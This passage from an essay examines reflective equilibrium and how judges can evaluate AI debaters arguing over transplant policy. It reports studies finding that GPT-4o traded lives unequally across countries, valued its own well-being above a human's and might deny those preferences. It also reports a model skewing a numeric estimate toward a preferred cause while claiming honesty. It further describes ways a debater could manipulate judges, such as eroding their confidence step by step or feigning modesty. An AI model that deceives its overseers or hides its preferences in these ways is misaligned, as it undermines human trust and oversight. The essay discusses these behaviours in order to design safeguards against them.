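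Daniels replies that the critics have the same problem. Brandt wanted to base moral principles on desires that had survived criticism based on facts and logic. But upbringing and social conditions shape desires as much as they shape judgments, and facts and logic alone won't remove that influence. The reply shows that Brandt's starting point was no freer of this influence than Rawls's, but it doesn't show that Rawls's is free enough of it.

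Defenders can also bring the critics' arguments into the process. For example, a person persuaded by Singer can give less weight to judgments about pushing people. Singer complains that a method that can absorb every objection is nearly empty. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon largely accepts this description, but points out that the method still forbids anyone to declare a class of judgments justified or worthless before reflection begins. He also denies that someone who reaches equilibrium conscientiously must be justified. When two people reach different equilibria, he would have them go back to where they diverged and ask who made the better decision.

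Baumberger and Brun build a similar limit into the method by requiring that enough of the resulting commitments have some credibility that doesn't come from their coherence. This matches the results on witnesses, where agreement could strengthen reports only if each report carried some information on its own.

Rawls's method works by making a person choose between things they care about. Someone who likes the expected-years principle but can't bear to rank the disabled patient last has to give something up, and will look hard for a mistake before doing so. An AI debater rewarded for consistency, however, can drop the awkward judgment without losing anything it cares about. It quickly makes its principles and judgments agree, without the reflection that was supposed to make the agreement worth having.

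### Whether there is a truth to be wrong about

Philosophers disagree about whether moral truth exists independently of what people would endorse, and the answer affects what coherence can establish. Moral realists think moral truth is independent in this way, so they regard Caligula as mistaken and coherence as at most evidence of truth. The strength of that evidence depends on whether people's starting judgments have any connection with the moral facts, which Brandt doubted.

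Street takes the opposite view, that what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values. She accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula would have reason to torture, although everyone else, given their values, has reason to stop him. Her view gives only limited support to a rule that rewards coherence, because coherence helps make a value judgment correct only for the person who holds the values. The hospital wants to know what follows from the values of its patients, staff and the public. If Street is right, a debater's consistency with its own principles doesn't answer that question, and the judge should check the debater's verdicts against those people's considered judgments.

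Rawls tried to avoid the issue. He described reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. By the 1990s he had stopped expecting everyone to reach the same equilibrium and hoped instead that people with different religions and philosophies would support the same political principles, each for their own reasons.

Joe Carlsmith asks why someone who thinks there are no moral truths to discover should systematize their values at all, when they could just stop if their principles lead to uncomfortable conclusions. A hospital has a practical reason to continue, because it needs a policy it can announce in advance and apply to everybody. But many coherent policies would meet that need, including the expected-years debater's, so the hospital can't use it to choose among them.

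### Coherent preferences in language models

Language models may already have values that are both coherent and objectionable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders. The pairs came from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Random choices would form cycles a quarter of the time.

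The researchers then tried to describe each model's choices with a utility function. Each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difference in average utility equals the square root in the denominator, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. The larger a model was, the better these utilities predicted its choices.

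Mazeika and colleagues measured how models traded lives in one country against lives in another by fitting the utility of saving $N$ people from a country with the curve $a\ln N+b$. When two countries have $a=1$ and their values of $b$ differ by 2.3, ten lives in the country with the lower $b$ are worth as much as one life in the other, since $\ln 10\approx 2.3$. GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that it might deny such preferences if asked directly. GPT-4o would still score well on a check for cyclic preferences.

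*Randomness, Not Representation*, a critical study also from 2025, traced the ranking of countries to the format of the question. When GPT-4o compared countries on a four-point scale with no middle option, it again favored some over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference," it chose that option for every pair.

This is strong evidence that the forced choice matters, but it doesn't settle which format better reveals the model's real view. The neutral answer could be that view or a polite response the model learned in training. A model that was only breaking ties should switch sides as soon as one option saved more people, so tie-breaking alone wouldn't explain a rate of ten to one.

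Other experiments differ on how much format matters. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 82 models chose one option in a voting problem 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompts changed models' scores on value-based decisions by only about 2.5%, compared with 9.3% on a questionnaire about their values. The two results are compatible because the second study's rewordings were meant only to make the prompts clearer, whereas the first study's changed whether the prompt emphasized individual risk or cooperation.

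Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the claim of coherence more strictly. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models then chose between each version and the same 30 other statements. If a model's values are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it. When models compared versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. When they compared the versions with the other statements, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences had no reversals.

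Larger models didn't do consistently better. Without extended reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25% of sequences, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. Extended reasoning raised all three scores, to 58%, 74% and 59%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 80% to 71%.

The test only checks that a model's choices never move in the wrong direction, so a model also passes if its choices never change. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80%, but showed a statistically significant upward trend in only 58% of its sequences, the lowest share of any model. Some of its apparent coherence may come from ignoring the feature that the researchers varied. A debater could likewise look consistent because it ignores everything about a patient except expected years.

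Coherence was lowest on the subjects people argue about most. Among models using reasoning, 39% of sequences about personal freedom and 43% of those about religion were free of reversals, compared with 89% of those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training data. If so, penalizing inconsistency would push a debater to adopt one side's view of religion without ensuring that it was the better side.

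Coherent choices also don't show how a model will act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. Blinded AI judges preferred the work done for a highly valued outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. The models may not have believed the promise. Still, a debater's consistent verdicts on hypothetical patients are weak evidence of how the same model would behave if it managed a real transplant list.

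### Judgments that count against a theory

Raising the penalty for inconsistency doesn't affect a debater whose answers never conflict, so judges need other evidence to catch one with bad values. One source is their own firmest moral judgments. Rawls treated the wrongness of racial discrimination and religious intolerance as "provisional fixed points" that a theory of justice should be able to explain. Before the debate, the judges could write down a few such judgments, for instance that belonging to an ethnic group with a short life expectancy should never lower a patient's rank. A debater would lose points for contradicting any of them, even if its answers were consistent with each other.

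Under the rules of probability, a theory can't be more probable than anything it implies, so a firm judgment limits how confident a judge can be in a theory that contradicts it. A judge who is 95% sure that ethnic statistics shouldn't lower anyone's rank can therefore be at most 5% sure of the unrestricted expected-years theory, and would be even less sure of Caligula's theory.

People have been equally firm about their prejudices, so a list written by judges two centuries ago might have included the subordination of women. Confidence is not a reliable filter either. Knight imagines someone with far-right commitments who feels some hesitant attraction to equality and liberty. Keeping only the confident judgments would remove the ones most likely to improve that person's views. The list should at least come from people with different backgrounds, and people should still accept its items when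 they are reworded. It helps to ask the public about particular cases because most people have no theory to protect.

A persuasive debater that knows the list can add one exception for each item and keep the rest of its theory unchanged, so the judges should keep some items secret until the debater has stated its principles. The debater can also lower the judge's confidence in the items. The 5% limit applies in both directions, so a judge who becomes 90% sure of the theory can be at most 10% sure of the judgment it contradicts. A debater could bring the judge to that point through small steps that each sound reasonable. To prevent this, the judge could record how sure they are of each item beforehand and ask for a specific argument against an item before lowering their confidence in it.

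### Debaters committed to rival theories

The judge may also fail to think of the consequences that would count against a theory. If separate debaters defended utilitarianism, Ross's duties and fair innings, each would have a reason to look for such consequences in the others' positions. This resembles the step from narrow to wide reflective equilibrium, in which a person tests a view against the leading alternatives. It would expose the expected-years debater's treatment of ethnic groups even if the judge and a lone opponent had both missed it.

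Agreement between rival theories can also be useful. The expected-years and fair innings theories both favor the 30-year-old over the 60-year-old when their need is equal, so the hospital could act on that verdict without deciding which theory is true. The theories disagree about the 30-year-old with cancer in Question 4, so the hospital needs to hear the argument between them in that case.

All this assumes that the debaters represent their theories well. Copies of one model may defend different theories while sharing assumptions, and Mazeika and colleagues found that even different models' preferences become more alike as the models grow more capable. A debater assigned to Ross's theory may then present a weak version of it that makes the utilitarian look good. The choice of theories also affects the result, because a view can win by being the least bad option. People who hold each theory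 should write or approve its opening statement, and the judge should be free to reject all the theories.

Because these debaters don't choose their theories, the judge can demand consistency within a role but can't carry a debater's statements over to other debates.

### Predictions about facts

Moral arguments often rest on factual claims that somebody can check later. The expected-years debater might say that doctors can estimate survival accurately, or that its policy won't discourage people from registering as donors. The judge could ask the debater how probable each claim is and score its answers when the data arrive. This would catch a debater whose conclusions depend on false beliefs or whose values distort its estimates.

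Such distortion is common. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates leaned toward the good cause. In one case, the good cause would get the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised the number of spots per giraffe until it reached 36 million, while claiming to give its honest best estimate. Alibaba's Qwen models were more likely to admit that they were aiming for the donation. The researchers warn that many of the biases are small and that their tests don't rank the models fairly.

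The same design would work on a debater. The judge could ask separate copies how long a patient will live, telling some that a high figure supports their side and others that a low one does. If the first group says 12 years on average and the second says 9, the debater's side is affecting its estimate. The judge can detect this without knowing how long the patient will actually live, even if each answer looks reasonable alone.

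Good forecasts aren't evidence of good values. Someone as cruel as Caligula could forecast well, because hurting people requires knowing what hurts them. A debater could also mislead the judge by making a series of safe predictions and then citing its record as a reason to trust it on the moral question. The opponent should therefore choose which predictions the debater has to make, and they should be about facts the debater's argument depends on. The judge should use the prediction scores only to decide how much to believe the debater's factual claims.

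### Credit for admitting uncertainty

A debater that is certain of a contested moral theory is probably overconfident, whichever theory it holds. Giving debaters credit for admitting doubt would weaken the incentive to be dogmatic, and an honest pluralist would not have to pretend that every case is clear. It would also help with models' tendency to be as confident about political statements as they are about math.

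However, someone has to know which questions deserve doubt. *UtilityBench* (2026) describes a set of questions, half of which a model should refuse to answer. Four models answered more than 70% of them. A simple hint that they could refuse made all four refuse more often, and they handled the questions that called for refusal better. Asking them to consider the risk of each question first did not reliably have the same effect. So models can easily learn to express more doubt, but it is harder to get them to express it about the right questions, especially in moral disputes, where no answer key identifies those questions.

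Doubt is easy to express, so a persuasive debater can use it for show. It might gain credit for modesty by conceding that ethics is difficult, then argue for the same ranking as before. The judge can test the concession by asking what follows from it. Suppose a debater says that it is 60% sure of the expected-years theory and 40% sure of fair innings. The theories rank the 30-year-old with cancer and the 60-year-old differently, so the debater has to say how it combines them. It could follow the more probable theory, hold a lottery with odds of 60 to 40, or give more weight to whichever theory implies that more is at stake. Philosophers haven't agreed on the right method, but each one has consequences for other patients, and the judge can hold the debater to the method it chose.
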